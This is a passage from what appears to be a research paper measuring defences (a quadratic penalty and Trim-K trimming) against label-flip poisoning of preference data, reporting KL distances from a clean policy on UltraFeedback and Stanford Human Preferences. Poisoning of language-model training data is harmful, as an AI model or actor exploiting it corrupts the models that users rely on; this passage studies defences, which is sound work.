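| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

In the 5% attacks, the defended policies are at least twice as far from the clean policy as the undefended one is. In the 30% attacks, the penalty helps on all three datasets, and adding trimming makes little further difference. The penalty had the same strength in every test, so a weaker one might have worked better against the small attacks.

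K is also hard to choose. The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, but plain Trim-K got worse as K rose against a fixed 20% attack on Stanford Human Preferences, from a KL of 0.074 with no trimming to 0.089 with 32% of the pairs removed. With the quadratic penalty, Trim-K improved slightly, from 0.039 to 0.036. In an experiment, the best K can be found by comparing each policy with the clean one, but a real defender doesn't have the clean policy.
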